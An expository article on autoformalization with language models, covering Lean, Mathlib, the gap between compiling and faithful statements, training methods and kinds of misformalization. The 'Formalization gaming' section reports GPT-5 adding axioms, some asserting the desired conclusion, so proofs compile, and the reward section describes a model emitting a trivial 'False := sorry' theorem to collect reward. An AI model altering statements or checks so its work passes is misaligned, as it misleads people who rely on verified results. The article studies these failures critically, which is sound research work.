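# Autoformalization with language models and the faithfulness of formal statements

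## What a proof checker verifies and what it leaves to the reader

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text or software requirements into a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. People have long done this translation by hand, which is slow. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formal proof of the Four Color Theorem took nearly five years and that of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, more than a decade. Language models now do a growing share of the translating. A computer can check the resulting proofs very reliably, but it checks each proof only against the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement makes the claim the original author had in mind.

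### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Examples include Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Mizar. Most recent work on autoformalization uses Lean, which first appeared in 2013.

A proof checker's verdicts are correct as long as a small part of the program is correct. The Lean reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proof terms, which record every inference in a proof. Almost nobody writes proof terms by hand. Users instead write tactics, short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction on n", and each tactic generates part of the term. A tactic may be very complicated, contain bugs, or have been chosen by a language model. None of this affects the validity of the proof, because the kernel rejects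 any term with a faulty step. Lean's developers also kept the underlying theory simple enough for other people to write their own kernels, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that one programming error lets a false theorem through. In 2026, Lean accepted a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People traced this to a bug in Lean itself, and the proof failed once the developers fixed the bug.

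Most Lean users also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers began in 2017. By May 2025 it held over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. Someone stating a theorem about compact sets can write `IsCompact` and use Mathlib's definition instead of writing their own, which saves a great deal of work. But the meaning of a formal statement then depends on the library's definitions, and may differ from what a reader would expect from its wording.

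### The parts of a Lean theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem double_pos (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < n + n := by
  omega
```

The name is `double_pos`. The first pair of parentheses introduces a natural number `n`, and the second introduces the hypothesis `h` that `n` is greater than zero. The conclusion is between the last colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=` and is a single tactic, `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic on whole numbers. Everything before `:=` is the statement, which means that if n is a positive natural number, then n + n is positive.

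A user who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then checks that the statement is well formed, prints a warning, and lets later theorems use the result as if it had been proved. Automatic translation usually produces a statement that ends in `sorry`, and an automatic prover usually starts from one. Axiom's *verify proof* tool takes such a statement and checks submitted proofs against it.

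Since `sorry` proves anything, readers of a finished proof need a way to find it, which Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed on the Lean community's forum. If someone uses `sorry` to "prove" that 1 = 2 and deduces from this that 3 = 4, the command `#print axioms` lists `sorry` among the things on which the result depends. For the theorem "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4", the command correctly reports no axioms, because a false hypothesis implies everything and the proof is valid. It gives no warning about the odd hypothesis because it does not examine statements.

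Users can also add axioms. The Lean manual shows how one false axiom yields a proof that 2 = 5, and warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. So a careful reader looks for `sorry` and unfamiliar axioms, then reads the statement. Lean has commands for the first two steps. For the last, the manual offers only the caveat that the check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning.

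### Compiling, provable, faithful

A formal statement compiles if the proof assistant accepts it as well formed and well typed, meaning that every name in it refers to something defined and every operation receives objects of the right kind. It is provable if a proof exists that the kernel would accept. It is faithful if it means what its natural-language source was intended to mean. A statement that compiles but is not faithful is a misformalization.

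These properties come apart even for a theorem from a first course in analysis. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, take the extreme value theorem in the form "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" and give three Lean versions of it. On the real line a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. The faithful version, with the proof left open, is:

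```lean
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The hypotheses are that K is compact and nonempty and that f is continuous on K. The conclusion is that f reaches its largest value on K at some point x in K, meaning that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

Suppose a translator leaves out `hne`, the hypothesis that K is nonempty. The statement still compiles, but it is now false. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point at which a maximum could occur. The English sentence does not mention nonemptiness either, because mathematicians assume it without thinking. A faithful translation therefore has to add a hypothesis that the source does not state, since a word-for-word translation would be false.

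Now suppose the translator keeps all the hypotheses and swaps the two quantifiers in the conclusion:

```lean
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This means that for every point y of K there is a point x of K with f(x) at least as large as f(y), which does not imply that f has a maximum on K. The statement compiles and is trivially true, because x can be y itself. The entire Lean proof is `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩`, which uses neither compactness nor continuity.

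A pipeline that only checks whether statements compile keeps all three versions. One that also runs an automatic prover will drop the version that allows the empty set, since no proof of it exists. It will keep the version with swapped quantifiers, which is likely to be easier for the prover than the real theorem. Mohammad and Sheikh point out that a prover's success does not distinguish the swapped version from the real theorem.

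Failure to find a proof doesn't show that a translation is unfaithful, either. The Collatz conjecture is easy to state formally, but nobody is known to have proved it. It claims that repeatedly halving a positive whole number n when it is even, and replacing it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. A faithful translation of a false claim must also be false, so it should have no proof. When a prover gives up on a statement, the translator may have made a mistake, the original claim may be false, or the prover may be too weak.

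### Statements, proofs and whole texts

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, distinguish between autoformalizing single statements, proofs, and whole theories. These tasks differ greatly in size, and the kernel protects against errors better in some than in others.

Translating a statement means producing something like the Lean theorem above, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Translating a proof means producing a formal proof with the same logical structure as a particular written argument. This differs from theorem proving, where any proof that passes will do. A textbook might prove the extreme value theorem by choosing points whose values approach the least upper bound of f and then passing to a convergent subsequence. A formal proof that cites a lemma from Mathlib instead would pass the kernel's check but would not be a translation of that argument. As long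 as the formal statement is faithful, any accepted proof still establishes the theorem, so a loose translation loses only the author's reasoning.

A whole text also contains definitions, notation and examples, which must be formalized before anyone can state the theorems. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a formal system for Euclid's geometry. Its lowest layer consists of primitive notions, such as points and the relation of lying on the same side of a line, and the axioms that govern them. The next layer defines angles and triangles from the primitives. Notation, lemmas and tactics build on those definitions, and theorems such as Pythagoras's come last. Mathlib already supplies the lower layers for much of standard mathematics, so translating single statements can look like a self-contained task. Newer fields lack these layers. Members of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to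 verify a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, had to formalize substantial parts of the young subject of condensed mathematics before they could state the theorem.

Mistakes in definitions are more dangerous than mistakes in individual theorem statements. If "triangle" is defined slightly wrong, every theorem about triangles is slightly wrong too, even though each one reads as it should. The kernel will still accept correct proofs of these theorems.

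### Why no checker can apply a test of faithfulness

A kernel checks formal objects against formal rules. It cannot check faithfulness, which is a relation between a formal statement and a piece of natural language, because natural language has no such rules. Mohammad and Sheikh contrast this with ordinary programming, where one can run the code on test cases. They write that there is no "executable bridge" between a sentence and its formalization.

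The English sentence alone also doesn't determine what the formal statement should be. The Lean version of the extreme value theorem above takes K to be a set of real numbers, which is what the sentence means in a calculus textbook. In a topology textbook, the same sentence would cover all compact spaces, and the Lean version would be only a special case. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of an essay that set out a programme for the field, Szegedy (2019) observed that mathematical texts hide assumptions in distant passages, refer to textbooks for "basic terminology", and sometimes use one term in subtly different senses. A translator has to resolve all of this by judging what the author meant.

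One could try to define faithfulness anyway, by way of the readers. Mohammad and Sheikh do so. For a natural-language statement N, they posit a probability distribution D<sub>N</sub> over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. A candidate F is then ε-faithful to N if

Pr<sub>I ∼ D<sub>N</sub></sub> [ T ⊢ F ↔ I ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where T is the background theory (Lean with Mathlib) and T ⊢ F ↔ I means that T proves F and I equivalent. In words: if one draws an acceptable formalization I at random, F is provably equivalent to it with probability at least 1 − ε.

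No checker can apply this definition, because nobody can write down D<sub>N</sub>, which stands for the verdicts of competent mathematicians. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that it stays implicit. Even if someone did write it down, the definition, taken literally, would count the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, with its quantifiers swapped, as perfectly faithful (ε = 0). That version is provable, as is every acceptable version, and any two provable statements are provably equivalent, since each can be proved without using the other. Min and colleagues point out that unrestricted equivalence would also make 1 + 1 = 2 the same statement as Fermat's Last Theorem.

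The natural repair is to limit how much mathematics the comparison may use, but someone then has to choose the limit. In an example from Min and colleagues, the trusted statement is that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. Replacing x² + 1 with 1 + x² makes no difference that a reader would notice. Replacing it with (x − 1)² + 2x also gives an equal expression, but some readers will need to work that out on paper. The integral equals exactly 1/4, so "1/4 > 0" is equivalent as well, yet most people would not call it a translation. Min and colleagues conclude that equivalence is partly subjective even between two formal statements. That seems right for borderline cases, but it should not be extended to clear ones such as the swapped quantifiers, which would not count as equivalent under any reasonable limit.

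A program can compare a formal statement with one that people already trust. In a forum discussion about checking proofs from untrusted sources, Rute (2025) proposed that one party write the reference theorem in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof if need be, and that the checker confirm that the submitted proof proves the same statement. This stops a prover from substituting an easier theorem. Whether the reference theorem is faithful still depends on the people who wrote and read it.

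### Where the idea came from

In the conference slides *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) traces the background of autoformalization to John McCarthy's 1961 paper on computer programs for checking mathematical proofs and to Donald Simon's 1990 doctoral thesis on checking number theory proofs written in natural language. In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) trained a neural translation model, of the kind then used for human languages, to turn LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, into the formal language Mizar. To their knowledge, nobody had used neural networks for formalization before.

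Their main obstacle was that hardly any texts existed in both informal and formal versions, so they generated informal text from formal text. The Mizar project already had software that rendered formal articles as readable prose for its journal, and they modified it to produce about a million pairs of sentences. The best model reproduced the original Mizar sentence exactly for 65.73% of 105,247 test sentences. More than half of the test sentences also occurred in the training data; on the rest, the figure was 47.77%. Both results are for machine-generated prose, which is far more regular than what mathematicians write.

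The scores also measure only whether the wording matches. On inspection, Wang and colleagues found that many of the outputs counted as wrong were correct paraphrases. They left a test of meaning to future work, and expected it to also find translations that were provable but differed in meaning from the source. Their training log contains a possible example. The source sentence says that the limit of the sum of two convergent sequences is the sum of their limits. After 2,000 training steps, the model translated it as "seq is summable implies seq is summable", which is true of any sequence. After 12,000 steps, it produced the correct sentence.

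Szegedy (2020), the published version of the essay, defines an autoformalization system as an AI that learns to read natural language content and turn it into machine-verifiable form, ideally with little human help. Szegedy argued that this was a promising path to general reasoning in machines, for software as well as for mathematics. The 2019 draft describes a simple design in which a translation module proposes several formal candidates for each sentence and a prover tries to prove or refute them, until the system finds one that is "correct, but not trivial". Szegedy conceded that the notion of triviality was "a bit fuzzy". Of the two mistranslations of the extreme value theorem, the prover would remove the false one, but only this fuzzy criterion could exclude the other. He also saw that if the filter was too weak, the system would train on its own mistranslations and go on to produce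 worse ones. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. After that, generating candidates began to look easier than filtering them.

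## How language models translate into a formal language

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a theorem in English and a request for a Lean version, it usually continues with Lean code. Developers try to improve the output by showing the model examples, training it on pairs of informal and formal statements, supplying library definitions, generating several candidates, and returning compiler errors to the model. Since 2025 they have also used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

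### Prompting with a few examples

Few-shot prompting needs no further training. The prompt contains a few problems with their formal versions, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern. In 2022 Wu and colleagues used this method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and program code, to translate contest problems into the formal language Isabelle. The answer to a contest problem is usually a number, but a theorem must be a statement, so they added the answer to each question. With two examples in the prompt, Codex correctly translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n.

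```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

The statement assumes that such a function exists on the natural numbers (`nat`) and concludes `False`, a standard way to express that something does not exist. The result surprised Wu and colleagues because the largest Isabelle library made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and almost no Isabelle code on the web came with matching English text.

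The main test used ten examples per subject. Of the 150 translations inspected by hand, 38 (25.3%) were perfect. The most common fault, in 46 translations, was a failure to connect a mathematical term with its formal counterpart. In an earlier trial, for instance, Codex translated "f is a linear function" as `linear f`, using a name it had made up. It got the problem right once the prompt included an example that explained what a line is. Another 26 translations had missing or inconsistent assumptions.

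Wu and colleagues then used Codex's translations to train a prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were syntactically correct. The prover found proofs for 782 of these, trained on them, and then proved 1,011. After a second round of training, it solved 35.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people had formalized by hand, up from 29.9% at the start. The best earlier system had reached 29.6%. If only about a quarter of the translations were perfect, as in the inspected sample, most of the theorems given to the prover did not match their sources. This hardly matters for training, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still a good example of a proof. But it also means that the prover's improvement is not evidence that the translations were faithful.

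Prompting alone works much worse in more advanced mathematics. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o with examples, and its statements compiled for only 4.04% of the problems in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate theorems. In a separate evaluation in *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reached 49.5% on ProofNet's test problems.

### Making training pairs

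Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task, requires thousands of pairs of informal and formal statements. Such pairs were still scarce, so developers generated the informal statements from formal ones, as Wang and colleagues had done with Mizar. This direction is also easier for language models. Wu and colleagues also had Codex describe 38 Isabelle statements in English, and 29 of the descriptions (76%) were more or less correct. They graded the descriptions more leniently than the formal translations, assuming that a human reader would correct obvious slips.

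Two well-known datasets, MMA (Jiang, Li and Jamnik, 2023) and Herald (Gao et al., 2025), apply this idea to whole libraries. A model describes each library theorem in English, and a translator is then trained to turn the description back into the theorem. The formal half of each pair is sound Lean or Isabelle, so the errors are mostly in the English. For example, one description written by Codex gave the central limit theorem without the assumption that the random variables are identically distributed. A translator trained on that pair would be trained to add a hypothesis that is missing from its source.

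Library theorems also differ from the problems that people want to translate. Huang and colleagues tested RAutoformalizer, a model fine-tuned on 243,000 pairs, on 1,000 textbook problems. It translated only 6.2% of them into statements that compiled and that a second language model approved.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, started instead with about 256,000 real problems in English. They used an existing translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer, to generate 16 formal candidates for each problem, kept the candidates that compiled, and chose one by majority vote. Another language model then discarded statements that were oversimplified or had contradictory hypotheses, which left about 183,000 pairs. The formal statements in these pairs may still mistranslate the English problems.

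They also wanted the model to reason about a problem before translating it. For 5,800 problems with trusted formal versions, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning from each problem to its formal version, following a template: restate the problem, identify its logical structure, list the concepts and find the Lean counterpart of each. Training instead on reasoning that Claude 4 had produced without the template gave worse results, with accuracy on one benchmark falling from 25.1% to 21.8%. Claude 4's reasoning had focused on solving the problems, which translation does not require.

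### Looking up definitions

A model can know what a problem means and still not know how the library expresses it. Wu and colleagues at StepFun give an example about a customer who needs at least 550 donuts, which come only in dozens at $7.49 per dozen. The smallest possible payment is $344.54, for 46 dozen. Claude 4 understood the problem but called a function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that does not exist in Lean. Kimina-Autoformalizer used only real Lean functions but charged $7.49 for each donut. StepFun-Formalizer, the model trained on the data described above, wrote a correct statement:

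```lean
theorem c : IsLeast {x : ℝ | ∃ n : ℕ,
    x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 * n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by sorry
```

Retrieval addresses mistakes like Claude's, though it would not have helped in the example about the price of a donut. A search program finds library definitions that seem relevant to the source sentence and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy their names instead of guessing them.

A list of definitions also does not settle which one the author meant. When Wu and colleagues asked Codex in 2022 to translate "An arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact", it confused products of numbers, products of sets and products of topological spaces. A search for "product" could return definitions of all three.

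Fifteen of the 150 competition problems needed a definition that Isabelle lacked, and someone has to write such a definition before the problem can be translated. Published scores often don't measure this work. In two of the three benchmarks used by Wu and colleagues at StepFun, some problems depend on additional definitions, which the researchers supplied in the prompt, asking only for the main theorem.

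### Sampling and repair

Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so developers can translate the same source many times and get different candidates. With one attempt per problem, StepFun-Formalizer's larger version matched a reference statement (a formal version already trusted as faithful) for 40.5% of problems in the benchmark FormalMATH-Lite. With 16 attempts, at least one candidate matched for 59.3%. Developers must then pick the right candidate without the reference. A majority vote that counts provably equivalent candidates as the same answer raised Kimina-Autoformalizer's accuracy on the same benchmark from 35.1% to 45.9%, but it will choose a wrong translation if the model makes the same mistake often enough.

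Another option is to use a judge, a language model that grades whether a formal statement is faithful. The more candidates it grades, the more likely it is to accept a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested a small judge on deliberately corrupted statements, and it rejected 92.22% of those based on miniF2F and 79.68% of those based on ProofNet, whose problems are harder. If a translator produces eight wrong candidates and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 48% for miniF2F (1 − 0.9222<sup>8</sup>) and 84% for ProofNet (1 − 0.7968<sup>8</sup>). Huang and colleagues therefore had the judge grade only the first candidate that compiled.

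In a repair loop, the model receives its candidate statement with the compiler's error message and returns a new version. The message identifies an unknown name or a type mismatch but contains no information about meaning, and a model can remove an error by deleting the hypothesis that caused it. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added a judge to the loop, and Kimina-Autoformalizer generated statements until one compiled and the judge accepted it. Human inspection of 50 problems found that 38% of single attempts were correct, compared with 54% when the loop used only the compiler and 84% when it used both the compiler and the judge.

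The loop takes many attempts and often fails. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6% passed on the first attempt, 49.0% within 100 attempts and 52.8% within 200. The rest never passed, because a judge can only select from the statements that the translator produces. *FormalEvolve* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to derive new candidates from earlier ones and a judge model from *CriticLean* to assess them.

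### What the reward functions reward

Most recent training uses some version of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model generates a group of outputs for the same source, and each output i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Training then makes the output more or less likely according to its advantage,

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. If two of eight outputs earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the successful ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A translator must therefore succeed occasionally before this training can improve it.

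The simplest reward is that of Huang and colleagues: 1 if the statement compiles and a judge approves it, and 0 otherwise. They needed only 859 problems in English, with no formal versions. The share of ProofNet translations that passed both checks rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. They also tried each half of the reward by itself. When they rewarded only compiling, the model learned to write the same irrelevant statement every time:

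```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

All of the model's outputs compiled, but the judge approved none. When rewarded only for the judge's approval, the model copied English from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of these outputs, but only 0.27% compiled.

With both checks the model at least attempted a translation, but the example that Huang and colleagues print is not a good one. The original theorem states that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function f is constant if its imaginary part is constant. One hypothesis in the Lean version is that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false. Another, meant to make the imaginary part constant, requires only that f(z) and f(w) have equal imaginary parts whenever f(z) = f(w), which is true of every function.

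The training could have taught the model to fool the judge. Huang and colleagues read 100 compiling statements from their model and found 38.8% correct, while a language model approved 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, which had not had this training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The language model overestimated correctness by about 12 percentage points in both cases, which is some evidence that the training did not have this effect. However, this language model was smaller than the judge used for most of the training, so the comparison could miss tricks that work only on the training judge.

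Wu and colleagues at StepFun used no judge at this stage. Their reward is 1 if a program can prove the output equivalent to a human-checked reference statement, and 0 otherwise. They allowed only a very simple proof search, so a faithful translation gets a reward of 0 if proving its equivalence to the reference takes more than a step or so. The method also requires a reference for every training problem, and the model is trained to match any mistakes in those references. Over 450 training steps, the smaller model's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 25.8% to 30.3%.

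Peng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the judge and left the translator unchanged. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches an expert's label and its answer is in the right format. *FormalEvolve* uses one of these judges, and Chen and colleagues used the same one in training ReForm. Any kind of mistake that this judge tends to miss could therefore appear in several systems.

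ReForm writes a statement, then a critique of it, then a revised statement, and continues until a critique finds no fault. The final statement earns 1 if it compiles and the judge considers it consistent with the source. Each critique earns 1 if a second judge considers it accurate. Chen and colleagues combine these rewards by working backwards from the end. The return for round t is

G<sub>t</sub> = clip(r<sub>t</sub> + γG<sub>t+1</sub>, 0, 1),

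where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward for the critique in that round, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and "clip" replaces any value above 1 with 1. An accurate critique therefore gives its round the full return of 1, even if the final statement is wrong. An inaccurate one gives it γ times the return of the following round. The return applies to the statement as well as the critique, so training does not penalize a wrong first attempt that the model goes on to diagnose correctly.

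The smaller ReForm model scored 57.3% on problems from the Putnam competition, an American contest for university students. It scored 52.1% when trained without the reward for critiques, and a model trained on the same data to translate in one pass scored 40.8%. Both language models that graded ReForm's results had also supplied rewards during its training, so high scores could partly reflect those models' biases. Chen and colleagues' human check is more reassuring, because people accepted 86.1% of the smaller model's translations of miniF2F and 69.4% of those of ProofNet, close to the automatic scores of 87.7% and 65.6%.

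*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a reward that requires neither references nor a judge. A second model translates the formal statement back into English, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of this translation and the source. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the general content of a sentence. Training with this reward raised average similarity by 0.156 over ordinary fine-tuning. However, this similarity is the same quantity the model was trained to increase, and two sentences that differ only in the order of their quantifiers can have very similar embeddings.

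### How the output responds to changes in the source

Ideally, a translator would give equivalent statements for two wordings of the same claim, and different statements when the claim changes. The first property is harder to test because models do not always give equivalent statements even for the same wording. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, ran logic problems three times each and found that models often translated identical sentences with different quantifiers. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another. When the models translated first and looked for a proof in a separate step, they gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% to 72% of the problems. A study of rewording therefore has to run each version several times, or it may mistake variation between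 runs for an effect of the wording.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests the second requirement on proofs. It makes small local edits to written proofs, such as changing a number, and uses a judge to assess whether the Lean output follows the edit. A model that has seen many similar arguments might write the usual proof instead of the edited one. Separate judges assess the statement and the proof, each seeing only its own part, and Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement.

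The separation matters because a faithful translation may not compile. If an edit introduces a mistake into the argument, a faithful translation should contain the same mistake, and Lean should reject it. Training that rewards only proofs that compile would push a model towards silently correcting the text. Such corrections help someone who wants the theorem proved, but they hide mistakes from someone checking the written proof.

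### Formalization gaming

A model that writes both the formal statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing the statement. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming and define it as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to compile when a faithful translation would not have. The definition does not require any intention to cheat.

Kim and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems in English. Each problem consists of some premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or, in some problems, uncertain. The model has to invent its own predicates and write the premises as Lean axioms, so no library constrains the translation. In the single-pass setup, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under three conditions. In the first, it was free to choose the answer. In the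 second, the researchers told it to prove a given answer or report failure. They ran each problem once for true and once for false, since faithful translations of consistent premises cannot support both. In the third, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the single-pass setup. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and when told to prove the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, which they used as a judge, considered the translation faithful in 95 of the 124 cases in which a model had proved a wrong answer. The hint did seem to have an effect, since 34.7% of the translations were judged unfaithful with it and 16.0% without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

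The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, and in the second it had to supply a proof without altering them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases analysed further, 59 added the desired conclusion as an axiom, and 12 added axioms that made the premises contradictory, so that anything could be proved from them. The model tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof. On the same problem, it often added an axiom in one run and none in another, and the runs with extra axioms had used more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). The setup may have encouraged this, because the model could not correct a poor translation from the first stage.

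DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage; its errors came earlier. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the two differently, could not derive the conclusion from the premise, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula for both, after noting in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Its proof succeeded, and its answer, "true", was correct.

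A program that compares the two stages can find every axiom that GPT-5 added, but it finds nothing in DeepSeek-R1's version, where the premise was wrong from the start. The single-pass setup doesn't allow this comparison, so Kim and colleagues looked for wrong answers and for problems in which a model had proved both directions, and had the judge read a sample of the correct answers. These checks will usually miss an unfaithful translation that leads to the correct answer. Their evidence that gaming is rare in single-pass generation is therefore weaker than their evidence about the two-stage setup.

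The judge was not fully reliable either. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six and raised some false alarms. In one of the six, DeepSeek-R1 had translated a conclusion about a design by Max with the predicate `Adores`, as if Max admired the design rather than made it. The model's reasoning mentioned the substitution, but the judge was given only the premises, the conclusion and the Lean code.

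## How a statement can compile and still say something else

Whether a proof of a misformalized statement is useful depends on the error. The proof still establishes the original claim if the formal statement is stronger than that claim, but it establishes nothing if the statement's hypotheses contradict each other.

### Effects on the claim

Take Euclid's theorem in the form "For every positive integer n there is a prime number greater than n." A faithful Lean version is:

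```lean
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by
  sorry
```

A translator who reverses the quantifiers gets `∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ ∀ n, n < p`, which means that a single prime is larger than every natural number. This is false, so an automatic prover will fail to prove it. That failure alone is weak evidence that the statement is false, but a proof of the negation is conclusive. The negation is easy to prove here because p is not larger than itself.

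Writing "implies" instead of "and" gives `∃ p, Nat.Prime p → n < p`, which is trivially true. The number 0 is not prime, so the implication holds for p = 0 whatever n is. The proof takes one line, and the only fact about primes it uses is that 0 is not prime, which should alert anyone who reads it to the mistake.

A statement is vacuously true when its hypotheses can never all hold. Suppose the translator writes the hypothesis as `(hn : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n)`. This says that every natural number is positive, which is false for 0, so the theorem would be provable with any conclusion. One can test for this by replacing the conclusion with `False` and looking for a proof. An ordinary proof of the original conclusion does not rule out vacuity, because it may never use the bad hypothesis. Euclid's argument, for example, still works here without it.

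*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. The source claims that if 2n − 1 is prime, then any n distinct positive integers include two with a certain property. The translator wrote distinctness as `i ≠ j ∧ a i ≠ a j` for all i and j from 1 to n. The correct form is `i ≠ j → a i ≠ a j`, meaning that different positions hold different numbers. With "and", the case where i and j are both 1 requires 1 ≠ 1. The hypothesis is therefore false for every positive n, so the theorem holds whatever property is in its conclusion.

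An extra hypothesis that can be satisfied makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. If the translator of Euclid's theorem adds `n < 100`, the prime 101 is enough to prove the formal statement. Ma's lecture slides, *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (2026), list extra hypotheses under "too strong", which describes the assumptions rather than the theorem.

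Competition problems that ask for a minimum often become weaker when formalized. For example, the minimum of x² + 1 over the real numbers is 1. A faithful translation uses Mathlib's `IsLeast`, which requires that some x attain this value. The translation `∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 + 1 ≥ 1` expresses only a lower bound of 1. With the wrong answer, 0, the same form is still provable, as `∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 + 1 ≥ 0`.

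A formal statement can be weaker than the original and still be hard to prove. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares a paper in which OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean code. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m, using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. Its proof is correct and far from trivial, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing the theorem with the paper. Lean does check that the weaker estimate is sufficient wherever the rest of the code uses it.

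A strengthened statement can still be true but harder to prove. For example, adding `p ≤ 2 * n` to the conclusion of Euclid's theorem turns it into Bertrand's postulate. Any proof of the stronger statement also proves Euclid's theorem, but a prover may fail only because of the added bound. Other strengthened statements are false. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, the source states that some positive k makes k·2ⁿ + 1 composite for every positive n. The Lean version states this for all k, which is false because k = n = 1 gives the prime 3.

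Finally, a formal statement may be about a different object from the original. The sine of 45 degrees is √2/2, or about 0.71, but Lean's sine function takes radians, so `Real.sin 45` is about 0.85 and a statement that it equals √2/2 is false. In other cases the formal statement is still true. One problem asks how many subsets of {1, …, 100} contain no two consecutive integers, and its translator used `Finset.range 100`, which is {0, …, 99}. The number of subsets is the same, so a proof of the formal statement would give the right answer, but Wang and colleagues still count it as an error. Whether a prover succeeds doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes, because the new claim may be true or false, and easy or hard to prove.

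### Values for undefined expressions

Many of these errors come from library conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs where mathematicians leave the result undefined. Mathlib's developers usually chose a default value, most often zero, so users don't have to prove that y is nonzero every time they write x / y.

| Expression | Value in Lean with Mathlib | Consequence |
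|---|---|---|
| `3 - 5` in the natural numbers | 0 | `a - b = 0` holds whenever a ≤ b |
| `1 / 2` in the natural numbers | 0 | 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n equals 1 for every positive n |
| `x / 0` in the real numbers | 0 | `1 / x = 0` has the solution x = 0 |
| `A⁻¹` for a singular matrix A | the zero matrix | `A * A⁻¹` need not be the identity |
| `sInf S`, the least element, for an empty set S of natural numbers | 0 | `sInf S = 0` does not show that S contains 0 |
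| the integral of a non-integrable function | 0 | an integral of 0 does not show that the function is integrable |
| `deriv f x` where f has no derivative | 0 | `deriv f x = 0` does not show that f is differentiable at x |

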